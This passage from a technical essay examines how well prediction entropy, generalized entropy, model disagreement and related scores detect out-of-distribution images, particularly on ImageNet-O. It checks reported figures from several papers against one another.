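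In a more striking case from the paper, a plain network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) has a mean entropy of 0.023 ± 0.135 on digits and 0.616 ± 0.688 on K-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The digits' mean lies within one standard deviation of the characters' mean, but the AUROC is 94.46%. Most digits probably have an entropy very close to zero, so a character needs only a slightly higher entropy to outrank them. A few very uncertain predictions can inflate the standard deviation without changing the ranking much.

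The evidence against entropy on ImageNet-O is therefore the low AUROC, not the overlap.

### Three oddities in the results

The AUPR values are much higher than those in the original ImageNet-O paper, where the best network reached 24.8%, because outliers make up a larger share of the test set. Manchingal and colleagues list 2,000 ImageNet test images in their settings. With 2,000 outliers, the chance level is 50%, compared with 16.67% in the original. The deep ensemble's 53.20% is therefore only 3.2 percentage points above chance.

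The Laplace-bridge model's result is stranger. Its entropy is lower on outliers than on ordinary images, the reverse of the expected order, and its AUROC of 41.08% is worse than chance. A confidence filter can produce such a reversal, as the invented example showed. But the standard deviation of the model's entropies on ImageNet-O is only 0.028, which would mean it is almost equally uncertain about 2,000 very different pictures.

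Its AUPR is also too low for its AUROC. On an equal mix, precision at recall r is r/(r + f), where f is the share of ID images flagged at that point. The average of f over all levels of recall is 1 − AUROC, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

AUPR ≥ (4/9) / (1.5 − AUROC)

For an AUROC of 41.08%, the minimum is about 41%, but the table lists 30.99%. The epistemic neural network also falls about three points below its minimum. Either these models were tested on a different mix of images or some of the entries are wrong, so the reversal is weak evidence about Bayesian networks in general.

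The plain network's calibration error is further evidence that the entropies are in bits. The network classifies 78.56% of ordinary images correctly, and its calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.40. Its entropy on these images is 6.386, which is surprisingly high for such an accurate classifier. In nats, this would be close to the uniform maximum of 6.91, and the top probability could average at most 0.13. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then be at least 0.65, well above the reported error. In bits, the same figure equals 4.43 nats, so the top probability could average up to 0.46, which is compatible with the reported error.

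The plain network is then badly underconfident, but its predictions are not close to uniform. It can still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Its average entropy on ImageNet-O is 4.56 nats, far above the maximum of 1.02 nats for a prediction with a top probability of 0.9, so it doesn't share the filter model's high confidence in the outliers. It is about as uncertain about them as about ordinary images, which is enough to defeat a detector that ranks images by uncertainty.

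### The filter or the number of classes

Manchingal and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor separation. One is the filter. The other is that ImageNet has many classes with unequal numbers of images, which they think makes all models less certain, even about ordinary images. Higher entropy on ordinary images would make outliers harder to distinguish.

To support their view, they tested the random-set network with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100, similar small photographs from 100 other classes, as outliers. The average entropy rose from 0.080 on CIFAR-10 to 0.578 on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC was 88.01%. This is good evidence that entropy can distinguish ID images from outliers that come from a similar source, at least for the random-set network, the only model in this comparison.

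The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because it changes both factors at once. The CIFAR-100 images did not pass through a confidence filter, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, all the same size. Either difference could explain the AUROC of 88.01%.

Other experiments have varied the number of classes without a filter. *MOS* (2021) trained networks on between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class. With wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as outliers, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 21.02% at 50 classes to 63.36% at 1,000. The average FPR95 rose more, from 17.34% to 76.94%, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). So the number of classes does matter, probably because an ordinary image's probability is spread over more similar classes.

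Unequal class sizes cannot explain this increase, because every class had the same number of images. They are probably a minor factor in ImageNet-1K too. The experiment could draw 700 images from any class, so even the smallest has more than half the average of 1,281.

But a large number of classes does not by itself reduce the AUROC to 55%. *In or Out?* (2023) tested 1,000-class networks on outliers that its researchers had inspected one by one, and MSP reached AUROCs of about 80% to 88% for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That pretraining may have included some of the outliers' classes, which could have inflated these results somewhat, but they are still far above the 54.28% of Manchingal and colleagues' plain network.

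Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 ID classes, and ResNet-50 still did no better than chance on their filtered outliers. Together, these results suggest that the filter is the main cause of the failure and that having more classes makes the task harder. The comparison is rough because the networks and outliers differ between the papers.

Manchingal and colleagues also replaced ResNet-50 with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, while keeping the classes and the outliers fixed. The plain transformer's average softmax entropy was 2.344 ± 1.224 on ImageNet and 2.862 ± 1.588 on ImageNet-O. The gap between these means is almost three times the plain ResNet-50's. They give no AUROC for this test, but the normal approximation suggests about 60%, up from 54%. For the random-set network, the averages were 2.740 and 4.424, which suggests about 68%.

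The number of classes stayed the same, so it cannot account for this improvement. The transformer may mistake different outliers for familiar images than the ResNet-50 filter does, or it may be better at detecting outliers of any kind. Researchers could test this by scoring a random, unfiltered sample from the same ImageNet-22K pool with both networks. If the transformer's advantage were much smaller on that sample, most of its advantage on the filtered outliers would come from making different mistakes than the filter.

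## What the entropy of a prediction can and cannot measure

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads probability across the classes it was trained on. It can be high for an ordinary picture and low for an outlier, even without adversarial filtering. An unfiltered sample of ImageNet-22K pictures would contain more outliers that entropy can catch, but entropy would still miss some.

### Unclear digits and unknown objects

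Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested how entropy handles images that fit more than one label. To make such images, they used a network that compresses MNIST's handwritten digits into short codes and can turn codes back into images. Blending the codes of two digits and decoding the result can give, for example, a shape between a 4 and a 9. They gave each new image several labels, drawn at random according to the probabilities a group of digit classifiers assigned to it. They discarded junk images, which they identified by disagreement among the classifiers. The final set, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Combined with equal numbers of ordinary digits, it forms Dirty-MNIST.

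The researchers then trained new networks on Dirty-MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as outliers. Softmax entropy distinguished clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the clothing images had entropies ranging from low to high, so they overlapped with both kinds of digit. A threshold low enough to catch most of the clothing images would also flag many ambiguous digits, which are in-distribution (ID).

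High entropy is correct for an ambiguous digit. If half of all readers would call a shape a 4 and the other half a 9, a good classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. But a picture of a shoe has no correct entropy for a classifier trained only on digits. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the label probabilities p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x) are undefined for any image that has zero probability under the training distribution. Training therefore teaches the network how uncertain to be about a blurred 4, but not how uncertain to be about a shoe.

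Because entropy can be high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images, it can be a poor guide in active learning, where a model should choose images it can learn from for people to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues gave networks a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network that chose images by entropy never got above about 50% accuracy, presumably because it kept choosing ambiguous digits. A network that instead favored images with unusual features reached 70% with 240 labels. When the pool held only ordinary digits, both methods reached 90%, but choosing by entropy took 245 labels instead of 160.

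This also helps explain why entropy does well on many standard tests. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy usually means the image is unfamiliar. In the same paper, the entropy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 94.4% with SVHN's house numbers as outliers and 89.4% with CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-O, entropy scored between 50.4% and 50.7% for three networks. One of them, VGG-16, is an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections, so its failure is further evidence that the filtered outliers fool networks other than the filter model.

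### Different networks, different entropies

Mukhoti and colleagues also make a theoretical argument against relying on the entropy of a single network. It uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data, and the identity

entropy of the averaged prediction = mutual information + average entropy of the single predictions

Mutual information measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give an unclear digit the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), they agree completely, so the mutual information is zero and the average prediction's entropy of 0.69 nats comes entirely from the individual predictions. If one network predicts (0.99, 0.01) for an unknown object and the other predicts (0.01, 0.99), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06 nats and the mutual information is 0.64 nats.

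Someone with only one of these networks would conclude that the unclear digit is much stranger than the unknown object. In general, if the entropies of the averaged predictions for two images differ by at most ε, and the mutual information is higher for the first image by more than δ, then at least one network in the ensemble must give the first image an entropy lower by more than δ − ε. This follows from the identity, because for a given entropy of the averaged prediction, higher mutual information means lower average entropy in the single predictions.

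The result is useful only when the two averaged entropies are close. A perfectly clear digit has an averaged entropy near zero, while an outlier on which the ensemble's networks disagree has a high averaged entropy, so the argument doesn't show that any single network would confuse them. The argument applies mainly to ambiguous ID images. It also guarantees only that some networks, possibly a small minority, get the order wrong.

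Chance differences between networks can affect how well entropy detects outliers, even on a data set with little ambiguity. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained several times from different random starting points. With the standard training loss, entropy distinguished CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an average AUROC of 88.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 3.4 points. In some runs, the network confidently labeled house numbers that looked like none of its classes.

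### Confidence far from the training data

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* also describes a 2019 proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that many networks can become almost certain about inputs far outside the range of the training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged.

A ReLU unit preserves multiplication by a positive number α, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). When any input x to the network is multiplied by α, the biases added at each layer disturb this scaling, but they matter less as α grows. Eventually each unit stays either on or off, and the logits then change linearly with α. If one class's logit rises faster than the others, its lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches one.

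The teapot from the three-class example had logits of 2, 1 and 1, an MSP of 0.58 and an entropy of 0.98 nats. Multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 5, raises the MSP to 0.99 and lowers the entropy to 0.08 nats, although the network has no new information about teapots.

This is a serious problem for data without natural limits, such as some physical measurements, but much less so for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. Making an image brighter cannot move it arbitrarily far from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* also questions whether a brightened digit should count as an outlier. The theorem therefore cannot explain the failures on ImageNet-O, whose pictures have the same pixel range as the training images.

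### Why many outliers get flat predictions anyway

Ordinary training does not explicitly train a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, yet the entropy of its predictions can often be used to detect them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* gives the best explanation in this literature, attributing this to two side effects of training.

The entropy of a prediction depends partly on how the classes are arranged in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector, and training tends to give these vectors similar lengths and spread them out evenly. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then about −1/(K − 1), which for three classes means 120 degrees. The features of each class cluster along its vector. This leaves a large region between the clusters, and an outlier whose feature falls there gets a prediction with high entropy.

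To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers fixed the last-layer vectors of a small network in various positions and trained the rest of the network on three digit classes. Accuracy was about 99.5% for every arrangement, but the network detected clothing well only if its vectors were evenly spread or free to move during training.

The second side effect is that a deep network acts as a filter for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar object usually has fewer of these patterns, or has them in unusual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and less aligned with any class. Apart from the added constant, a class's logit is

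‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ

where w is the class's weight vector, h is the feature and θ is the angle between them. Halving the length of the feature halves the logits. The cat's logits of 4, 1 and 0 would become 2, 0.5 and 0, which raises the entropy from 0.27 to 0.75 nats. This is the scaling behind Hein and colleagues' theorem, but in the opposite direction: magnified inputs make a network more confident, while weak features make it less confident.

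In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on black-and-white images of digits, each 9 × 9 pixels, and then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the most confident predictions were noisy, but all contained shapes that resembled digits.

In a broader test, each of five small image sets served in turn as the ID data, with the other four as outliers. A ResNet-18 achieved an average AUROC of 88.4% with entropy and 87.7% with MSP. Entropy therefore fell 11.6 points short of a perfect score. The researchers attributed 4.2 of those points to confident predictions in unfamiliar regions and to ambiguous training images, because a score based on how common a feature is could recover that much. They attributed the other 7.4 to outliers whose features coincide with those of training images. This division depends on the accuracy of their estimate of which features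 are common, but it suggests that overlapping features are a bigger problem than confidence far from the data.

Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the overlap. An EfficientNet fine-tuned on five specialized sets, including satellite images and flowers, reached an average AUROC of 99.5% with entropy. However, the outliers for each set came from the other four, and flowers are easy to tell from satellite images. The paper limits its conclusions to ID data with little ambiguity and to unrelated outliers that were not selected to fool a network, but ImageNet-O meets neither condition.

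### What the smaller probabilities add

No formula based only on the softmax probabilities can distinguish an image of a cat from an image of a teapot if the classifier gives both the same probabilities. When the probabilities differ slightly, one formula may detect a difference that another misses.

Several of the usual formulas belong to one family, the Rényi entropies:

H_a = ln(Σ p^a) / (1 − a)

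As a approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary (Shannon) entropy. Setting a = 2 gives the collision entropy, −ln Σ p², which is the negative logarithm of the chance that two random draws from the prediction give the same class. As a goes to infinity, only the top class matters, and the score ranks images exactly as MSP does. Increasing a gives less weight to the small probabilities.

On overconfident networks, entropy and MSP often perform almost identically, because a high top probability leaves little room for entropy to vary. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, the standard CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 88.4% with entropy and 88.2% with MSP against SVHN. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise found no significant advantage for entropy on ordinary networks. Entropy became clearly better only after they changed the training to produce flatter predictions.

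The method computes each logit as the negative distance between a feature and a learned center for the class. It multiplies these logits by 10 during training but not afterwards. Suppose a cat's feature lies at distances of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 from the centers for cat, dog and horse. With the factor of 10, the cat class gets a probability of 0.936, which keeps the training loss low. Without it, the probabilities are 0.415, 0.307 and 0.278, and the entropy is 1.08 nats out of a possible 1.10. The predicted class is the same, but the probabilities for dog and horse are no longer close to zero.

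Training the same distance-based network without the factor and rescaling its logits afterwards worked less well, so the benefit comes partly from what the network learns. An earlier version of the paper, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), did report some gain from entropy on ordinary networks, but also found that the change in training mattered considerably more. The image experiments used small pictures and at most 100 classes.

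Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, kept the network unchanged and altered the formula instead. Their generalized entropy is

G = Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. They recommend γ = 0.1 and include only the 100 most probable classes out of 1,000. With γ = 1 and all classes included, G would equal 1 − Σ p², which ranks images exactly as collision entropy does. A small γ instead magnifies tiny probabilities. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of only 0.00001 adds 0.32 to the score, about half as much as a class with a probability of 0.99.

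Three invented predictions over 1,000 classes show the effect. The first two have the same top probability, 0.99, but different probabilities for the other classes. The third represents an ordinary picture that could belong to either of two classes. In the first and third, every class not listed has a probability of 10⁻⁸.

| Prediction | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for one class, almost 0.01 for another | 0.06 | 16.8 |
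| 0.99 for one class, 0.01 shared equally by the other 999 | 0.13 | 31.9 |
| Almost 0.5 for each of two classes | 0.69 | 17.3 |

Both scores rank the second prediction above the first, whereas MSP gives them the same score. But Shannon entropy is by far the highest for the ambiguous picture, while GEN is highest for the prediction that spreads a little probability over hundreds of classes. If outliers tend to produce such predictions, GEN can detect some that Shannon entropy would rank below ambiguous ID images.

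The advantage depends on very small probabilities. If the unlisted classes in the ambiguous picture had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸, its GEN score would rise to about 33 and the order would reverse. Liu and colleagues use only the 100 most probable classes because random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities could otherwise dominate the score.

The supplement to *GEN* (2023) reports AUROCs on ImageNet-O for six networks that classify the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes:

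| Network | MSP | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 56.1% | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| BiT | 57.2% | 60.4% | 66.1% |
| RepVGG | 61.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| DeiT | 63.7% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| Swin | 78.9% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Average | 66.6% | 69.0% | 73.7% |

GEN beats Shannon entropy on every network, by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 points on unfiltered wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The larger lead would make sense if the filter removed outliers with low top probabilities but left some of the information in the smaller probabilities. GEN's gain is large on ResNet-50-D, which is closely related to the filter model, but its AUROC of 64.2% is still poor. Swin and ViT score much higher, but their results are harder to interpret because these versions were probably pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which may include some of the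 outliers.

GEN's FPR95 on ImageNet-O averaged 77.8%, practically the same as Shannon entropy's 77.7%. The supplement lists Shannon entropy's average as 70.7%, but this is evidently a mistake, because the six individual results average 77.7%. GEN ranks the outliers better overall, but it does not catch more of them at the 95% threshold.

Entropy can also measure what happens inside a network before the final prediction. *EOOD* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information is lost between successive blocks of layers. It selects the most useful block by comparing ordinary images with versions cut into nine pieces and shuffled. On ImageNet-O, this method reached an AUROC of 61.7% with VGG-16 and 69.7% with a wide ResNet-50, compared with 52.3% and 51.4% for MSP. The network therefore still contains at least some of the information about these outliers that MSP misses.

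### Whether label uncertainty is the wrong question

A better formula may not be enough if the classifier never learned what makes an outlier different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is the basic flaw of detectors built on ordinary classifiers. As it applies to entropy, their argument has four steps:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
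2. A classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart.
3. Its entropy measures uncertainty about which of these classes to choose.
4. This uncertainty can be high for ID inputs and low for outliers, so some errors will remain however well the classifier does its job.

They illustrate the second step with a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. To recognize a cat, the network needs only features that airplanes and trucks lack, and dogs have many of those features too. When they used dogs as outliers, even a score that measures distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. A better formula for the probabilities would not help much, because the network computes them from these features.

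Li and colleagues examined ImageNet images that human annotators had judged to fit more than one label. Networks were much less certain about these than about other in-distribution images, and scores based on logits or probabilities separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about ordinary images, and detection was close to chance. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images, these scores also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average across 14 networks and several sets of outliers.

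One of their examples is weaker. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, instead of flagging them as outliers. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its examples are not outliers under the class-based definition, and accepting them is correct.

Li and colleagues also consider several remedies. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "everything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. In another, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of sample outliers. It became better at detecting new classes in most datasets, but its accuracy on altered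 images of known classes fell by more than 10%.

They also argue that measuring ignorance instead of total entropy would not solve the problem, because unlimited training data would remove the uncertainty about a model's parameters, yet outliers would still exist. In an experiment with a single trainable layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is less convincing for whole networks. Enough data can determine the weights of a single layer, but deep networks can make the same predictions on all in-distribution images and still make different predictions on other images, so these differences need not disappear with more data.

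The best reply is that entropy can be useful even though the two questions differ, just as a fever is evidence of infection even though a thermometer doesn't measure infection. Entropy is useful evidence if a network's predictions are usually less certain for outliers than for ID images, and *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* explains why this often happens. Mukhoti and colleagues add the condition that few ID images are ambiguous. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that MSP often remains among the best methods on standard tests, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. A network trained on a thousand classes also has to learn far more distinctions than one trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

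The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fits both sides of the dispute. Probability-based scores succeeded at finding misclassified images, as one would expect of measures of label uncertainty. On convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive at detecting outliers as the outliers grew more distant from the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores for outliers mostly measured how badly a feature fits the main patterns of the training features.

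Entropy is not guaranteed to catch any particular outlier. Using it to detect outliers relies on unfamiliar objects lacking the features that the network uses to recognize its classes. A T. rex that resembles a triceratops has some of those features, so entropy may miss it.

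## Disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty

Two networks trained on the same photographs might confidently give a T. rex different labels, such as triceratops and crocodile. Their disagreement suggests that the training photographs did not determine the answer. Many researchers therefore use the amount of disagreement among several models as the anomaly score.

### How total entropy splits in two

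Suppose M models predict the probabilities p_1 to p_M for an image, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. The total entropy is the entropy of p̄:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

Writing the p̄(c) in front of the logarithm as the average of the single predictions gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m [−Σ_c p_m(c) ln p̄(c)]

Adding and subtracting ln p_m(c) inside the brackets then separates each model's own entropy from its distance to the average:

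H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. When p is one model's prediction and q is the mean of all the models' predictions, the average divergence over the models is the mutual information. Researchers usually treat the average entropy of the models' predictions as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

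Three pairs of predictions over two classes show how the parts behave, in nats:

| Predictions of the two models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

As with the unclear digit and the unknown object earlier, only mutual information distinguishes the first two pairs. However, it misses outliers for which every model predicts the same high-entropy distribution, because their mutual information is zero.

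If two models both predict (0.95, 0.05) for an outlier, total entropy is low and mutual information is zero. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, so it cannot reveal an outlier that every model confidently assigns to the same class. It can help only if the models make different mistakes. This is possible on ImageNet-O because the filter required only that a ResNet-50 be confident, so other networks may choose different labels.

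### Where the models come from

In principle, the average should cover every setting of the network's weights, counting settings more if they fit the training data well. In Bayesian statistics, this weighting is the posterior distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers use a sample of models.

The networks in a deep ensemble differ because researchers train each one separately from its own random initial weights. Training takes a lot of computation, so an ensemble usually has only five to ten networks, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). A sample this small can easily miss less probable answers.

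Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are active after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off and runs the same image through the network many times, producing a slightly different prediction on each pass.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, which is wide in directions where the training loss hardly changes and narrow where the loss rises quickly. Each random draw from this distribution gives a new model. For large networks, researchers often apply the method only to the last layer.

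Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, argue that the networks sampled by ensembles and dropout are too similar. Training starts with the input features that best predict the labels, so separate runs tend to rely on the same ones. In a small demonstration, they trained networks on three clusters of points, one per class, and tested them on a point far from all three clusters. There was one class that none of the 50 separately trained networks or 1,000 dropout passes favored, although other weights that fit the training data well would have favored it.

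### Searching for a model that disagrees

Their method, QUAM, deliberately looks for the missing models. It repeats the following search for each test image:

1. Take the trained network as the reference model, and record its prediction for the image and its average loss on the training data.
2. Pick a class, and adjust the weights step by step to raise the probability of that class for the test image.
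3. Penalize any rise in the training loss beyond a small allowance, and make the penalty stronger as the search goes on.
4. Start again from the reference model for each of the other classes.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the reference model's prediction and that of every model found along the way, and average these values, giving more weight to models that fit the training data well.

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the test image shows a dog, the search cannot change the prediction to "cat" without also worsening the predictions for the dogs in the training data. A lion shares some features with cats and others with dogs, so a change in the weights can change its predicted label without changing those of the training images. QUAM can therefore flag an outlier even if ordinary training would always produce the same confident prediction.

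Its score is not exactly mutual information, because it measures the distance from the reference model instead of the average prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues scored the competing methods in the same way. Their reference model was a pretrained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, with 21.5 million weights. They tested it on the 2,000 ImageNet-O outliers and three different samples of 2,000 ordinary ImageNet images. They also used the scores to find ordinary images that the reference model had misclassified:

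| Score | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own entropy | 0.626 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of retrained last layers | 0.562 | 0.657 |
| Random walk through last-layer weights | 0.677 | 0.772 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.680 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of different-sized networks | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| QUAM | 0.753 | 0.904 |

Every measure of disagreement except the retrained last layers detected the outliers better than entropy did. Entropy was better at detecting misclassified images than every measure except QUAM, which is consistent with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results.

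Schweighofer and colleagues write that dropout outperformed the ensemble of different-sized networks on ImageNet-O, but in their results the ensemble had the higher AUROC. Dropout was ahead only in AUPR, with 68.3% to the ensemble's 67.3%, where chance was 50%.

The retrained last layers probably did badly because they were too similar to one another. With the rest of the network fixed, training the last layer is a convex problem, so it has no separate local minima and the ten runs reach similar weights. QUAM also changed only the last layer, yet it had the best result in the table. The network's features evidently allowed other answers, but retraining from new random weights did not produce them.

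QUAM's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Schweighofer and colleagues chose its learning rate and three other settings using the same ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A images they tested it on. They report that the search was fairly stable when these settings changed. QUAM's false positive rate at the 95% threshold was 77%, hardly better than the 78% for the different-sized networks.

QUAM also requires a lot of computation. The ImageNet experiments took about 100 GPU-hours, or around 45 GPU-seconds per image, so a service that receives a million images a day would need more than 500 GPUs running continuously. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that training one more network for an ensemble takes more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. But an ensemble needs training only once, whereas QUAM starts a new search for every image. Limiting the search to the most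 probable classes reduces the computation, and this version still beat dropout when both used the same amount.

### How the choice of loss changes the score

Mutual information is only one way to turn disagreement into a number. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the loss one could expect to avoid by learning which model is right. The result depends on the loss:

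- Log loss gives mutual information.
- Brier loss, the squared error of the probabilities, gives the average squared distance between the single predictions and their average.
- Zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, gives the average gap between the probability of a model's own top class and the probability it gives to the top class of the average prediction.

If one model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.6, 0.4), the mutual information is 0.063 nats and the Brier version is 0.045. The zero-one version is zero, because both models choose the same label.

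Hofman and colleagues compared the three on ImageNet-O with EfficientNetV2-S, a pretrained network. They applied the Laplace approximation to its last layer or used dropout just before that layer, and drew 20 predictions per image. Each of three runs set the 2,000 outliers against 2,000 random ImageNet images. The AUROCs were:

| Source of models | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
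| Laplace approximation | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |

Mutual information was the best measure for both sources of models. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because log loss penalizes overconfidence. Another likely reason is that mutual information is sensitive to small probabilities. If two models assign probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 to a class, that class adds 0.0032 nats to the mutual information but only about 0.00002 to the Brier version. The GEN score's success on ImageNet-O also suggested that small probabilities contain information about filtered outliers.

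The ImageNet experiments include neither a deep ensemble nor the network's plain entropy, so they do not directly show how much disagreement adds. Schweighofer and colleagues' reference model matches EfficientNetV2-S in size and accuracy, so both teams probably used the same network. In Schweighofer and colleagues' test, the reference model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.626 and QUAM had 0.753. Mutual information with the Laplace approximation reached 0.789 in the ImageNet experiments, and it does not need QUAM's search for each image. The comparison is rough because the ordinary images and the exact scores differed.

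On unfiltered outliers, the Laplace approximation with mutual information reached 0.811 for scenes from Places365, 0.935 for the small photographs of CIFAR-100 and 0.994 for house numbers. ImageNet-O was the hardest of the four sets, but only slightly harder than Places365.

Hofman and colleagues warn against treating mutual information as the best measure for every kind of outlier, since a test score also depends on how the test's makers chose the outliers. Mutual information was also not the best measure for selecting images for people to label. The zero-one version needed the fewest labels, perhaps because a new label is most useful where the models predict different classes.

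### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between plausible models rather than a lack of knowledge. They consider an image with two possible classes about which nothing is known, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for the first class. The mutual information is then only 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69. It reaches the maximum when half of the plausible models assign probability 1 to one class and half assign it to the other, even though more is known in this case, because every probability except 0 and 1 has been ruled out.

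Mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give 0.020 nats, while (0.95, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.25) give 0.042, although the probabilities differ by 0.2 in both pairs. Wimmer and colleagues make this point with two equally wide ranges of probabilities, for which they list 0.04 and 0.08 bits. A direct calculation gives a much smaller difference, 0.039 against 0.043 bits.

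They also criticize the idea that the two parts of total entropy, average entropy and mutual information, measure separate kinds of uncertainty. More training data should not change how ambiguous the test images are, but with CIFAR-10 the average entropy started high and fell as the training set grew. This supposedly aleatoric part had evidently included some epistemic uncertainty. When they reduced the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and average entropy rose, but mutual information usually stayed very low.

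Wimmer and colleagues also found that the split between mutual information and average entropy depended on how they obtained the models. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the added uncertainty was mutual information, whereas in a deep ensemble the average entropy also rose. As one remedy, they suggest representations that go beyond ordinary probability distributions, a category that includes sets of probabilities.

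These are good reasons not to read mutual information as an amount of ignorance, but an outlier detector only needs a score that ranks outliers above other inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who all helped write the criticism, still found mutual information the best of their three measures for detecting outliers.

One of the original objections, from Wimmer and colleagues, was that mutual information does not always behave properly when predictions spread out around an unchanged average. The later paper weakens this objection by showing that such spreading can never lower mutual information.

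Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as the expected information gain, or how much an image's true label would be expected to reveal about which model is right. Under this interpretation, an image should get the highest score when two models are certain of different labels, because the true label would settle which model is right.

### Whether disagreement shrinks in larger models

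*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found that larger networks disagreed less on handwritten digits. Mutual information, the measure of disagreement, fell as the number of units grew, both for ensembles of ten simple networks and for dropout. One might expect the opposite for separately trained networks, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less regular and its effect on detection was worse. With house numbers as outliers, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data, the combination closest to a modern ImageNet classifier.

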